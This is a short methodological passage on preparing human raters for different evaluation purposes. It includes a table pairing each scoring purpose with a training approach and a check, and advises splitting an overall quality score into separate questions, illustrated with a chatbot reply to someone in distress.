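Before training raters, researchers can ask whether two careful raters could disagree and both be right. If so, training should make sure raters understand the task without trying to change their judgement. If not, it should teach them to find the right answer.

| Purpose of the score | Preparation | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Find factual errors | Practice on known answers, with feedback | Accuracy on new items |
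| Apply a policy | Detailed guidelines, examples and practice | Agreement with the policy's intended labels on new items |
| Collect specialists' opinions | Explanation of the scale and discussion of misunderstandings, without pressure to agree | Range of scores, reasons given and each specialist's consistency |
| Learn what users prefer | Brief instructions and practice without correct answers | Match between raters and users, and consistency on repeated items |

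A single score for overall quality may serve several purposes, so researchers should split it into separate questions. For a chatbot's reply to someone in distress, raters could check whether a helpline number is correct and whether the reply contains any disclaimer the company requires. Psychiatrists could judge the clinical risk, and people who might use the service could say whether the reply would make them want to keep talking.
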